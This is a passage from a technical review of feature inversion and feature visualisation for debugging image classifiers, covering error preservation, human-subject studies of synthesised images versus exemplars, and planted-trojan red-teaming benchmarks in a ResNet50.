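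Defenders answer this objection by first finding a unit that may matter to the prediction, then using the image only to interpret it. *DiG-IN* (2023) uses a diffusion model to edit a real photograph so that a last-layer unit responds more or less strongly. In photographs of prairie chickens, raising one suspect unit's response added dry grass, and lowering it removed grass. This is activation maximisation with a strong prior, but the same order of steps suits inversion. An engineer could measure which components of a slice's feature vector favour the wrong class, then compare inversions with and without them.

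### Images that no longer produce the error

An inversion of a misclassified photograph should show the features the network detected when it made the mistake. If the network classifies the inversion differently from the photograph, the inversion does not reproduce the mistake it was meant to explain.

Teterwak and colleagues checked how often this happens. They took 500 photographs from 50 ImageNet classes, reconstructed each one from its class scores, and ran the reconstructions through the classifier again. The table gives the share of reconstructions that the classifier assigned to the same class as the original photograph.

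| Classifier | Originals it had classified correctly | Originals it had misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet152 | 54% | 35% |
| Standard ResNet152 | 49.3% | 29.9% |

A perfect reconstruction would preserve every prediction, because the target was the list of class scores, which included the wrong prediction. Instead, about two thirds of the robust network's errors and 70% of the standard network's errors were lost. These figures come from one type of generator and small images of 64 by 64 pixels, so they may not apply to other methods. However, the difference is in the same direction for both networks, and it is unfavourable for studying errors.

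Teterwak and colleagues saw no such difference by eye. Misclassified photographs seemed to be reconstructed as faithfully as the others, so they inferred that the photographs were well represented and that the mistakes came from badly placed decision boundaries. That may be true, but the check also shows that a reconstruction can look faithful to a person and still fall on the other side of a decision boundary from the original. They do not report whether the changed predictions went to the true class or to a third class. Where a prediction changed to the true class, a reader who searches the reconstruction for the cause of the error is studying an image that the model classifies correctly.

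Errors may be harder to preserve because the wrong class often scores only slightly higher than the next class, so a small mismatch is enough to change the result. The generator may also make an unusual photograph look more typical. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

An overall match rate can hide a much lower rate on the errors. Neukirch and colleagues' rates of 63% to 81% for full feature maps combine correct predictions and errors. If a network misclassifies a quarter of its photographs, an overall rate of 63% could come from 72% on those it classifies correctly and 36% on the errors.

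Averaging a group's feature vectors can remove the error before the synthesis begins. Because the last layer is linear, the scores of the averaged vector are the average of the individual photographs' scores. Suppose a model gives one photograph of a dog the scores 5 for "dog", 6 for "wolf" and 0 for "fox", and gives another photograph of a dog 5, 0 and 6. Both predictions are wrong, but the average scores are 5, 3 and 3, so "dog" has the highest. A perfect inversion of this target would produce an image that the model classifies correctly. This can't happen if the model gave every photograph in the group the same wrong class, because that class then also has the highest average score.

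An engineer can run the check on a slice as follows:

1. Apply the rest of the network to the target itself. If the target is an average and doesn't produce the wrong class, split the group by predicted class and average again.
2. Invert the feature vectors of individual misclassified photographs, from several starting points each. Run the images through the failing model with the same resizing and cropping that it applies to photographs.
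3. Count how many images receive the original wrong class, how many the true class and how many another class. Do the same for correctly classified photographs of the same kind, with the original prediction as the reference.
4. Run the images made from the slice's target through the model too, and note the gap between the wrong class and the right one. Don't use an image to explain the error unless the model makes the error on it.

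A better inversion method can pass this check. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) used an optimisation loop and accepted an image only if the model gave it the same class as the original and its activations matched the original's far more closely than those of randomly paired examples match each other. The correlations between activations were generally close to 1, but many of the images from late layers looked like noise, and people seldom recognised them. Teterwak and colleagues' generator produced readable pictures, but the model often gave them a different class from the originals.

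### A different route through the network

A synthesised image can produce the right output without affecting the network as a photograph does. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested this for activation maximisation. They synthesised an image for each class in the last layer of InceptionV1, then compared activations at every layer. If the image made for "cat" reflects how the network processes cats, it should activate much the same units as photographs of cats.

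They measured similarity with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the units from least to most active. They then put the result on a scale with two reference points:

$$\text{normalised similarity} = \frac{r_{\text{synthetic}} - r_{\text{different}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{different}}}$$

Here r_same is the average correlation between two photographs of the same class, r_different the correlation between photographs of different classes, and r_synthetic the correlation between the synthesised image and photographs of its class. If these were 0.6, 0.2 and 0.24 at some layer, the score would be 0.1, so a synthesised image of a cat would be hardly more similar to photographs of cats than a photograph of an aeroplane is.

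The score was roughly zero throughout the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these images do not explain how the network processes natural images. They tested one network and one standard method of synthesis, and other similarity measures gave the same results. The low scores extended into middle layers that earlier work had associated with parts of objects. A difference confined to the earliest layers might not have mattered much, since a picture can represent a cat in unusual colours or textures.

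The result applies only partly to inversion. If an inverted image closely matches a photograph's activations at the chosen layer, it also matches them at every later layer, because those layers compute their activations from the matched ones. Activations at earlier layers aren't constrained to match, and Feather and colleagues found that they generally differ from the original's. An inversion can therefore be good evidence about the information at the chosen layer but poor evidence about which parts of the photograph produced it. For example, if an inversion of a late layer shows a wheel, the network may have computed that layer's feature vector from a wheel in the photographs or from a round clock.

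Inversion has an advantage over activation maximisation here if the target comes from a real photograph, because the target is then within the range that photographs produce. A target that is an average, or a difference between averages, may fall outside that range.

An engineer can calculate the same normalised score for inversions, using photographs from the slice and from unrelated groups as reference points. A low score before the chosen layer is a reason not to draw conclusions about how the network arrived at the vector. But the image isn't necessarily trustworthy if the score is high, as Geirhos and colleagues note of their own check. A stronger prior might well raise the score, but a generic photograph of the right class might also raise it and would reveal nothing about the slice.

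Geirhos and colleagues also proved that activation maximisation can't guarantee an understanding of an arbitrary network. They assume that the method works perfectly and gives the user the images that produce a unit's highest and lowest possible responses, together with those responses. The user then has to predict the unit's response to a new image. Without further knowledge, the prediction with the smallest guaranteed error is the midpoint between those two responses. If responses run from 0 to 1, guessing 0.5 is wrong by at most 0.5, and seeing the two images doesn't improve that guarantee.

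A plausible reading of the image can be wrong because many different functions reach their highest and lowest values on the same images. One unit might give its highest response, 1, to a certain striped pattern, its lowest, 0, to a blank image, and 0.9 to most zebras. Another might respond identically to the pattern and the blank image but give only 0.1 to most zebras. Their synthesised images would be the same. Geirhos and colleagues show that this problem remains even if the user knows that the function is a neural network, or that it is convex. They could guarantee that a user would predict responses accurately only for very simple functions, such as a constant or a straight line with a single input. For functions that change slowly enough from one image to the next, the user could at least tell whether a response would be closer to the maximum or the minimum.

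The theorem doesn't formally cover inversion, because an inverted image has a known feature vector rather than an extreme response. Similar reasoning seems to apply, since two networks can agree on one synthesised image and disagree about most photographs. But the theorem concerns the worst case for a user who has only the synthesised images. An engineer with a failure slice also has the photographs, their labels and the model, and can test a prediction by running the model on new images. So the theorem is a strong reason not to accept an inverted image as proof of how the model behaves, but it doesn't rule out using the image as a source of ideas.

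Geirhos and colleagues recommend feature visualisation for exploring a network but not for confirming a claim about it, and always together with other methods, including looking at real images from the dataset. They also show that someone who controls a model can make the visualisations misleading without noticeably changing the model's behaviour on ordinary photographs, so an outside auditor should not rely on the visualisations.

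### Seeing what one expects

The remaining source of error is the viewer. Late-layer inversions are often fragmentary, and people tend to see familiar forms in such images. Psychologists call this pareidolia, and common examples are seeing faces in clouds and animals in tree trunks. According to one influential theory of perception, the brain combines visual input with expectations, and relies more on expectations when the input is weak or ambiguous.

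Psychologists can induce the effect. In *No common factor for illusory percepts*, Lhotka, Ischebeck and colleagues (2023) showed 82 adults noisy images for 150 milliseconds each and asked whether there was a face in them. Half of the images in the first block contained a face that was easy to detect, and half of those in the second contained one that was hard to detect. The researchers had told participants that the third block would be the most difficult, but its 40 images were pure noise, so every face reported there was a false alarm. The same people also did a version of the task with letters instead of faces.

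Someone who reads an inverted image is often in a similar position, because they have usually looked at photographs from the slice first and may already have a theory about the failure, as the experts did in AttributionScanner's case study on birds. An engineer who has just looked through forty photographs of dogs behind fences may see a fence in a few crossing lines in the inversion.

This probably also affects some people more than others. *Anomalous visual experience is linked to perceptual uncertainty and visual imagery vividness* found that people with more vivid mental imagery were more prone to see faces in noise, and that suggestive instructions may influence this relationship. It also linked these experiences to people's lack of confidence in what they had really seen. Neither experiment used images synthesised from a network, so they support the general concern but don't show how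 often an engineer would make this mistake.

A reading may be wrong if people who know nothing about the slice describe the images differently, as Barlow's crowd workers did, or if a reader finds the expected object in images where it has no reason to appear. A simple control, based on the block of pure noise, is to mix the slice's inversions with others made in the same way from random groups of correctly classified photographs, without telling the reader which is which. If a reader reports a fence in 12 of 20 inversions from the slice and in 11 of 20 controls, the fence probably comes from the reader or the prior.

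Better priors can also help with this problem, because a clear picture leaves less for the viewer to fill in. But a generator can then add the missing object itself, and viewers may have even less reason to doubt a sharp fence than a few crossing lines. Comparing several samples helps guard against a chance resemblance in one picture, but it won't stop a viewer from finding the same expected object in all of them.

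A wrong reading does little harm as long as someone tests it before acting on it. The defenders' most general reply, that a reading is only a hypothesis, therefore depends on such tests, and the studies of Barlow and Feature Accentuation reported none. A team that collects thousands of new photographs because of an untested reading is treating the image as confirmation.

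## Tests of whether people can read synthesised images

Several research groups have run controlled experiments on how much people learn from synthesised images. Some experiments test recognition by asking participants what an image shows, and others test prediction by asking them to use the image to work out how the network will respond to other pictures. An engineer with a failure slice needs to predict which new photographs the model will get wrong, and seeing a fence in an inversion is of little use if it doesn't help with that. The main experiments on feature inversion test recognition, while the evidence on prediction comes largely from activation maximisation.

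### Recognising an image made by inversion

Feather and colleagues study *model metamers*. In colour science, metamers are physically different lights that look identical to people. A model metamer is an image that differs from a photograph but produces nearly the same activations at a chosen layer of a network. Making one is feature inversion with a single photograph's features as the target. Feather and colleagues start from white noise and use no image prior, because a prior can hide how far the images that match those features are from anything a person would recognise.

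The researchers took 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 categories such as bear, bicycle and oven, and made metamers of them at several layers of each network. Online participants saw an image for 300 milliseconds, then a patch of visual noise, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. In an earlier laboratory pilot, people identified about 89% of ordinary photographs, and the online participants did at least as well. For each photograph, a participant saw either the original or one of its metamers, so nobody could recognise a metamer from having seen the original.

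The first experiment had 22 participants and covered five ImageNet classifiers, including AlexNet and ResNet50. Metamers from the earliest layers were easy to recognise because they were near-copies of the photographs. Recognition fell with depth and came close to chance at the last layers, although each network classified its own metamers as accurately as it classified the photographs. A second experiment, with 21 participants and five networks pretrained on larger datasets, gave the same result. Participants' wrong answers for the late layers had no detectable pattern, such as consistently mistaking one animal for another. Late-layer metamers were still hard to recognise when networks were trained without labels or trained to rely less on texture.

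These results reflect how loosely a late layer's features constrain the image. Engineers usually add a prior to avoid images that look like noise, so Feather and colleagues also synthesised images for AlexNet using the total variation penalty and the limit on pixel values from Mahendran and Vedaldi. Recognition improved, but the images were still far less recognisable than photographs.

The prior made the activations match less well, as it had in Mahendran and Vedaldi's own tests. With the strongest smoothness penalty, only 2 of the 400 images for AlexNet's first layer met the standard for a successful match, so the researchers used weaker penalties for the early layers.

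Adversarial training helped more than the smoothness penalty. Feather and colleagues tested five adversarially trained networks, with 20 participants for the ResNet50 versions and 20 for AlexNet. People recognised the metamers of every adversarially trained network significantly more often than those of its ordinary version. Training with random changes of the same size did not have this benefit. Late-layer metamers from the adversarially trained networks were still not fully recognisable. Feather and colleagues warn that a choice between 16 icons inflates the scores, because people can pick the right icon even for a severely distorted image.

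The most robust encoder won't necessarily produce the most recognisable metamers. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.31, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.099). Two modified versions of AlexNet were about equally robust, but one produced much more recognisable metamers, especially in its middle layers. That version smooths the signal before each reduction in resolution, which prevents fine patterns from turning into false coarse ones.

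Like people, other networks generally failed to recognise late-layer metamers. Across 219 layers of visual models, people and other networks largely did best on metamers from the same layers. Feather and colleagues suggest using other networks to screen for unrecognisable images. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* goes further and describes other models as just as suitable as people for evaluating metamers. That may be reasonable for judging whether an image shows a bear or a bicycle, but it doesn't follow that a network can judge whether an engineer would find the common element in a failure slice.

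The experiments measure only whether people can recognise the images. Participants did not have to predict how a network would treat another picture, and the photographs served to show how well people do under good conditions, not as a competing explanation. The results also support running such tests rather than relying on inspection. Feather and colleagues looked at a few examples before each experiment and could see the largest effects, but the images varied so much that the researchers could not reliably predict the outcome.

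### Predicting which photograph activates a unit

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how well people could predict a unit's responses from images synthesised by activation maximisation. Earlier studies with people had concentrated on a network's final decisions, but this one tested 45 units in the intermediate layers of InceptionV1. Each unit was a whole feature map, meaning one feature's responses averaged over all positions in the image.

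For each unit, participants saw nine reference images that activate it strongly and nine that activate it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. In one condition, the researchers synthesised the reference images with the method of Olah and colleagues, which uses the Fourier form and random shifts. In another, the reference images were exemplars. Participants in a control condition saw no reference images.

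The ten participants in the main experiment chose correctly 82% of the time with synthesised images and 92% of the time with exemplars. Without reference images, they performed close to chance. The synthesised images conveyed information about the units, but the exemplars, which the researchers had included as a simple baseline, conveyed more. Participants were also more confident with exemplars, and their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster.

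In a second experiment with 23 people, those who knew about convolutional networks or feature visualisation did no better than lay participants (p = 0.44). The main experiment also included units that experts had picked because their synthesised images looked easy to interpret. Participants did slightly better on these than on random units, but the difference was not significant, and exemplars were still more helpful than the synthesised images.

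Accuracy also depended on the number of reference images. With a single strongly activating image, accuracy was 65% for a synthesised image and 73% for an exemplar. Publications often print just one synthesised image per unit, which gives readers considerably less evidence than participants had in Borowski and colleagues' main experiment.

The exemplars may have done better partly because matching a photograph to other photographs is easier than matching it to an unfamiliar kind of picture. But Borowski and colleagues chose photographs as test images because people who use these explanations need to understand how a model responds to natural inputs. An engineer studying a failure slice needs to understand this too.

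Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues repeated the comparison online for *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), with more people and a subset of the original units. Exemplars again helped people more. The 130 people who saw synthesised images were right 65% of the time, and the 130 who saw exemplars were right 84% of the time. This gap of 19 percentage points was almost twice as large as in the laboratory.

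### Predicting the effect of covering a patch

Defenders of synthesised images argue that exemplars can't separate features that usually occur together. Photographs that show a dog's eyes usually also show its face, so the exemplars for a unit that responds to eyes may look much like those for a unit that responds to faces. A synthesised image might show only the eyes. If so, it should help people predict how the unit's response changes when part of a photograph is hidden.

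Zimmermann and colleagues made this the main experiment of their 2021 paper. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit in InceptionV1 and made two versions of it, each partly covered by a square patch 40% as wide and high as the picture. They placed the patch where it reduced the unit's response most in one version and where it left the response highest in the other. Participants saw both and chose the one they thought would activate the unit more, so chance was again 50%. The experiment covered 18 units and had 250 online participants, 50 in each of five conditions.

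People were right 67% of the time with synthesised references and 60% of the time with no references, a difference of about one correct answer over the 18 trials each person completed. They scored between 66% and 67% with exemplars, with exemplars blurred everywhere except the most important patch, and with a mixture of five exemplars and four synthesised images. Only the condition without references differed significantly from the others.

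People could do fairly well without references because a photograph's main object often activates the unit. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated that always choosing the version with the main object less covered would be right about 63% of the time, as would always choosing the version whose patch hid the more uniform area, such as plain sky. Accuracy with synthesised images was only about four points higher than with these rules, which require no knowledge of the unit. Two of the researchers took the test and scored at most six points higher than the online participants.

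The test may be too coarse to settle the argument about eyes and faces. A patch that covers 16% of a picture will often hide a good part of a dog's face along with its eye, and Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the patches' fixed size and shape limit precision. The task was easy for one unit that seemed to respond to yellow and black, but for most units people performed close to or just above chance. The experiment therefore leaves open whether synthesised images can isolate a small feature in favourable cases, but it shows that, on average, they did not give people the better understanding of causes that their defenders had claimed.

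### Larger networks and less extreme photographs

InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, was already an old network by then, and larger networks might have had units that are easier to interpret. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this with Borowski and colleagues' task. They compared nine networks:

- GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, WideResNet-50, DenseNet-201, ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B, a vision transformer, all trained on ImageNet
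- versions of ResNet-50 and ViT-B trained in the manner of CLIP on 400 million images with captions
- an adversarially trained ResNet-50

More than 1,900 people took part. The researchers kept recruiting until at least 63 participants per network had passed the quality checks, and 30 people judged each unit.

Neither larger networks nor larger training sets made the units easier to interpret. With exemplars, participants were right about 80% of the time for every network, and most of the differences between networks were not significant. Synthesised images helped participants less than exemplars did for every network tested with both. The researchers synthesised no images for the two vision transformers because there was no generally accepted method at the time.

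More accurate classifiers tended to have less helpful synthesised images. This could be a property of the networks, but the synthesis method may also have put newer networks at a disadvantage, because its developers had tuned it mainly for GoogLeNet. For each network, Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the number of steps and the setting that makes the images differ from one another, but they could not revisit every choice in the method.

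Adversarial training also helped here. Participants did significantly better with synthesised images from the robust ResNet-50 than with those from the ordinary one, and better than with those from any other network except GoogLeNet. Feather and colleagues found a similar benefit for inversion, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on one technique or one task. Even for the robust network, though, exemplars were far more helpful than synthesised images.

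In the main experiment, participants chose between photographs from the two extremes of a unit's responses to ImageNet. When the researchers repeated it for the ordinary and CLIP-trained ResNet-50 with less extreme photographs, accuracy with synthesised images fell close to chance, which is the most worrying result for anyone who relies on these images. Accuracy with exemplars also dropped sharply. The strongly activating photographs in this version came from the 99th percentile, so they still activated the unit more strongly than 99% of the dataset did.

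This drop is more surprising because the 99th-percentile photographs probably activate a unit for much the same reasons as the most extreme ones do. The units' responses tapered off smoothly, with no separate peak at the top to suggest that the strongest responses came from a different kind of image. Participants had evidently learnt to recognise extreme cases without learning how the unit behaves more generally.

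The table compares the prediction tests. All of them concern activation maximisation, and chance is 50% throughout.

| Experiment | Network | Participants | No references | Synthesised images | Exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, nine strong and nine weak references | InceptionV1 | 10 | Close to chance | 82% | 92% |
| Borowski and colleagues, one reference | InceptionV1 | 23 | Not tested | 65% | 73% |
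| Zimmermann and colleagues (2021), online repeat | InceptionV1 | 260 | Not tested | 65% | 84% |
| Zimmermann and colleagues (2021), covered patch | InceptionV1 | 250 | 60% | 67% | 66–67% |
| Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), extreme photographs | Nine networks, seven with synthesised images | At least 63 per network | Not tested | Lower than with exemplars | About 80% |
| Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), 99th percentile | Ordinary and CLIP-trained ResNet-50 | At least 63 per network | Not tested | Close to chance | Well below the result for extreme photographs |

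### Later claims of more readable images

These experiments tested an older way of making images, and a better method might do better. Fel and colleagues tested MACO, their method of making images with fixed Fourier magnitudes, on VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer. They used the covered-patch task, where chance is 50%. They report 191 participants, while *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a thesis that includes the MACO work, gives 174. The four conditions were no references, images made with the older Fourier method, and MACO images with and without the mask that fades out unimportant regions.

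Fel and colleagues present the study as evidence that MACO's images help people more than the older ones do. Because it tests prediction, it is more relevant to debugging than a rating of how good the images look. But the study had no exemplar condition, so it can't show whether MACO closes the gap Borowski and colleagues found.

The result is also hard to apply to intermediate layers, because each unit in the study was in the output layer and stood for a class, such as "white shark". A participant who recognises a shark in the reference images can choose the version of the photograph in which the shark is less covered, without knowing which features of the shark the network uses. For an intermediate unit, there may be no such object to look for.

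The vision transformer was still the hardest network to interpret. In Fel and colleagues' statistical model, its score was 0.49 below ResNet50's and 0.35 below VGG16's, and both differences were highly significant. If these are differences in log-odds, as is usual for right-or-wrong answers, a gap of 0.49 would mean, for example, that people are right 60% of the time on one network and 71% on the other.

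*VITAL* (2025) claims a further improvement. Its method also uses activation maximisation, but adjusts the image so that the distribution of its features resembles that of real images. The paper reports that VITAL's images were more interpretable to people than those of earlier methods. Its main study had 58 participants and three tasks:

- judging images of a class against the class label
- judging images of an intermediate unit against real images that activate it
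- describing an image of a class in their own words, without seeing the label

All three tasks measure whether the image is recognisable or resembles something known. Free description gives participants no list of options to guess from, so it is the most demanding task and has no fixed chance level. It is also the closest to what an engineer does with an unfamiliar inversion. However, correctly describing an image as a shark does not show that a participant can predict which photographs the network will classify as sharks.

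The task with intermediate units judges synthesised images against exemplars, but doesn't test the exemplars as an alternative explanation. The image that most resembles the exemplars presumably scores highest, yet an engineer who has the exemplars could look at them instead. A synthesised image would be more useful if it revealed something the exemplars leave unclear, but that wouldn't raise its score in this task. *VITAL* notes that the field lacks comprehensive benchmarks and clearly defined measures for such images.

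More recent work has moved away from single units. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) tests features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a feature vector as a combination of a few directions from a large set. The features come from six models: DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP, SigLIP and two ordinary vision transformers. For each feature, participants saw a visualisation, the images that activate it most, and heat maps. In one condition, they described the feature in their own words. In the other, they made a prediction about the model by clicking where they expected the feature to appear in a new image.

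Clicking on a location is a better test for debugging than choosing between two extreme photographs, because the participant has to find the feature in an ordinary scene. But participants saw the visualisation together with the exemplars and heat maps, as Barlow's crowd workers did, so the scores don't measure the visualisation's contribution separately. Neither *VITAL* nor *Capability ≠ Interpretability* repeats the direct comparison between synthesised images and exemplars, so the figures in the table are still for networks from 2023 or earlier.

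### From a unit to a failure slice

Each question in the prediction tests had a definite answer, because the researchers could measure a unit's response to every photograph. The equivalent question for a failure slice would be which of two new photographs belongs to the slice, or which one the model will get wrong. None of these experiments asked people that, so their percentages don't transfer directly to inverted images of slices.

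The comparison with exemplars still matters, because an engineer with a failure slice always has exemplars, namely the misclassified photographs. An inversion is therefore only worth making if it adds something to them. The closest test of this is the mixed condition in the covered-patch experiment, where people who saw both exemplars and synthesised images did no better than people who saw only exemplars. However, each mixed set contained five exemplars instead of nine, so the synthesised images replaced some exemplars rather than adding to a full set.

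Feather and colleagues tested inversion, but their case was easier than a slice in two ways. Each of their targets came from one photograph, so an image that matched it exactly was certain to exist, whereas the average of a slice may have no exact match. Their participants also only had to tell apart broad categories such as bears and bicycles. An engineer studying misclassified dogs already knows that the photographs show dogs and needs to notice something more specific, such as a fence, so an inversion could be recognisable as a dog and still not help.

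It is less clear whether the poor results for the 99th percentile carry over. The photographs in a failure slice needn't activate any single unit extremely strongly, which suggests that an engineer's task would be closer to the harder version. But inversion doesn't exaggerate the response as activation maximisation does, so the inverted image might look more like ordinary members of the slice, or the relevant feature might be too faint to notice. An experiment would have to compare the two techniques on the same slices to find out.

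Some practical lessons are safer to apply. People did much better with several reference images than with one, so an engineer should show a colleague inversions from several runs, not just the most attractive one. Familiarity with neural networks gave no measurable advantage, so a specialist's confident reading should be checked as carefully as anyone else's. An adversarially trained encoder is likely to give more readable images with either technique, as Barlow's design assumes.

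A team could also run a small prediction test on its own slice. One group would see the inversions and another the exemplars, and both would try to pick out further members of the slice from photographs that the team had held back. The photographs from outside the slice should be correctly classified images of the same class, because otherwise people could succeed just by recognising the class, such as dogs. As a guide to the cost, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000, or less than four dollars per unit.

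## Controlled tests of whether explanations help people find a fault

People can read an image correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about a model. To test whether an explanation is useful for debugging, researchers therefore have to check people's conclusions against the model's behaviour. Controlled studies have found that explanations can help people find the fault, make no difference, or mislead them into doing worse than they would without one.

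### Hypotheses from real photographs

*Where Does My Model Underperform?* measured how well people do with exemplars alone. The model was a ResNet-18 that detects objects in everyday photographs, with no planted faults. For each of five kinds of object, including giraffes and broccoli, the researchers took four groups of photographs from Domino, four from a similar algorithm called PlaneSpot, and, for comparison, four random samples of the model's errors. This gave 40 slices from the two algorithms and 20 random groups.

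The participants were 15 computer science students who knew some machine learning. Each saw 12 groups without knowing where the groups came from. For each group, they looked at 20 photographs with the errors marked, wrote down one error hypothesis and selected the photographs that fitted it.

To check each hypothesis, the researchers then used CLIP to search for photographs of the same object that matched the description, confirmed up to 40 by eye, and measured the model's accuracy on them. A hypothesis counted as correct if this accuracy was more than 20 percentage points below the model's accuracy on 100 typical photographs of the object. They found the required minimum of 15 matching photographs for 136 of the 180 hypotheses.

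Participants' hypotheses were correct 73% of the time when they were based on Domino's slices, 49% when based on PlaneSpot's slices and 35% when based on random errors. Domino's slices therefore helped, but the difference between PlaneSpot's slices and the random errors was not statistically significant. The percentages changed with the method of checking, though their order stayed the same. They fell to 53%, 41% and 20% when the researchers compared each accuracy with the accuracy on all photographs of the object, and rose to 89%, 67% and 48% when they searched for matches in a different way.

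Domino groups images by CLIP's feature vectors, while PlaneSpot uses the failing model's own. The result fits the earlier evidence that an outside encoder often groups errors better. However, the algorithms also differ in other ways, and the gap between them was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059).

A coherent slice could still lead participants to a wrong hypothesis. Participants found the algorithms' slices easier to describe than the random errors, and their descriptions fitted about 13 of the 20 photographs, compared with 9 for the random errors. But how many photographs a hypothesis fitted was almost unrelated to whether it was correct (a rank correlation of 0.06). Among hypotheses that fitted at least 15 photographs, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses about the two algorithms' slices.

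The researchers suggest that this happens because the algorithms look for errors. Suppose a model misses 10% of giraffes, whether or not there are zebras beside them, and a collection has 300 photographs of giraffes with zebras. The model misses 30 of these giraffes, and an algorithm could easily fill most of a display with them. A participant would notice the zebras and wrongly conclude that they cause the errors. An inversion of the group's average feature vector might well show stripes, which would make the wrong hypothesis look better supported.

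Participants also disagreed with one another. Three people saw each of the 40 slices. All three gave equivalent hypotheses for only 25% of the slices, including one that showed broccoli on pizza, and they gave three different hypotheses for 30%. In a pilot study, people had often described a slice as a combination of two groups, such as silhouetted giraffes or giraffes with a striped animal, so the final instructions asked for a single group.

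### Planted faults and synthesised images

If researchers plant a fault themselves, they know the correct answer in advance. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 in a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. Each fault, which they call a trojan, makes the network give a certain wrong class when a trigger is present. They used three kinds of trigger:

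- a patch, such as a small picture of a smiley face, anywhere in the photograph
- a style, such as wood grain, applied to the whole photograph
- a natural feature, meaning an everyday object, such as a fork, that happens to be in the photograph

The natural features most resemble an ordinary failure slice. To plant the fork fault, the researchers relabelled photographs containing forks as "cicada", about one training image in 1,500. The network then classified 31% of validation photographs with forks as cicadas. Forks had become a spurious feature for cicadas, which made photographs containing forks a failure slice. The patches and styles had a stronger effect, changing the network's answer in 82% to 100% of cases.

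The researchers tested nine methods of revealing the triggers, none of which is feature inversion. Each method used the network and the wrong class, but no photographs labelled as containing the trigger. Eight use activation maximisation or closely related techniques to search for a whole image or a patch that raises the activation of the wrong class or of units linked to it. The ninth, SNAFUE, synthesises such patches, then looks for real image patches with similar feature vectors and shows people the real ones.

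For each method, 100 people saw ten images per fault and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine methods together. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with the averages for each kind of fault calculated from the published results.

| Method | Patches | Styles | Natural features | All 12 faults |
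|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR, which reconstructs a trigger as a small pattern | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Images for inner units, Fourier form | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| Images for the class unit, Fourier form | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Images for inner units, drawn by a small network | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Images for the class unit, drawn by a small network | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| Adversarial patches, optimised as pixels | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
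| Patches from an image generator, adjusting its internal values | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| Patches from an image generator, retraining it | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
| SNAFUE, real image patches | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| All nine together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

Some synthesised images clearly helped people name a fault, especially when an object triggered it. No single method reached 50% overall, and showing all nine together was not significantly better than showing the best one. No method worked reliably for faults triggered by a style.

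The choice of image prior mattered as much as the choice of unit. For the class unit, switching from the Fourier form to images generated by a small network raised accuracy from 12% to 37%. The researchers used existing software for both, so better settings might have improved the Fourier images. But an engineer who tried only one form could easily have concluded that the network had no fault.

Casper and colleagues warn that multiple-choice questions can make a method look successful when it has failed. TABOR's images looked essentially like noise, yet 45% of people chose the right answer for a jellybean style, perhaps because the noise resembled jellybeans more than the other options. People chose between words for natural features but between pictures for the other two kinds, so the table's columns are not strictly comparable. The researchers also caution that networks tend to learn planted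 associations strongly, which may make them easier to find than ordinary faults.

An engineer with a failure slice already has misclassified photographs and could look for forks in those, but the study had no condition in which people saw such photographs. SNAFUE, whose patches come from real pictures, allows a rough comparison. Its patches led people to the right object 77% of the time, close to the 80% for the best synthesised patches.

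When the researchers used CLIP instead of people, its average confidence in the right answer was at most 21% for any method. An image that a person clearly recognises as a fork may therefore score badly with an automatic judge, which is a reason to be cautious about using networks to screen synthesised images.

A later competition used the same faulty network and added a harder task. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, report that five teams tried to name four secret triggers, all everyday objects, using any method. Two teams named all four, two named three and one named only the spoon. Of the two teams that named all four, one used a retrained image generator and the other used TextCAVs, which produces no images. TextCAVs turns words into directions in the network's feature space, measures how strongly each direction affects the wrong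 class, and looks for words whose effect is much larger in the faulty network than in an ordinary one.

These specialists knew a fault existed, so their success does not show that an engineer would notice one unprompted. An engineer may also have no faultless version of the model for comparison. But the tie suggests that measuring how a network responds to many candidate words can be as effective as synthesising images, at least for triggers that have a simple name.

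Another team found that maximising the class score tended to hide the trigger behind the ordinary features of the class. The team switched to an objective based on cosine similarity, but its images still showed the problem. Inversions of a slice's average may have the same problem, because features common to all dogs can obscure a fence.

### Counterfactuals against a grid of pictures

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, came closer to testing inversion. They wrote a program, Two4Two, that draws two kinds of abstract animal made of blocks, called Peeky and Stretchy. Peeky has a pair of legs moved inwards, and Stretchy has them moved outwards. The program also controls the animal's colour, block shape and posture, and the background.

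The researchers made colour a clue to the class. When leg position was ambiguous, red animals were more likely to be Stretchies and blue ones to be Peekies. Block shape correlated with leg position in the other cases but gave no extra information in the ambiguous ones. Background and posture were unrelated to the class.

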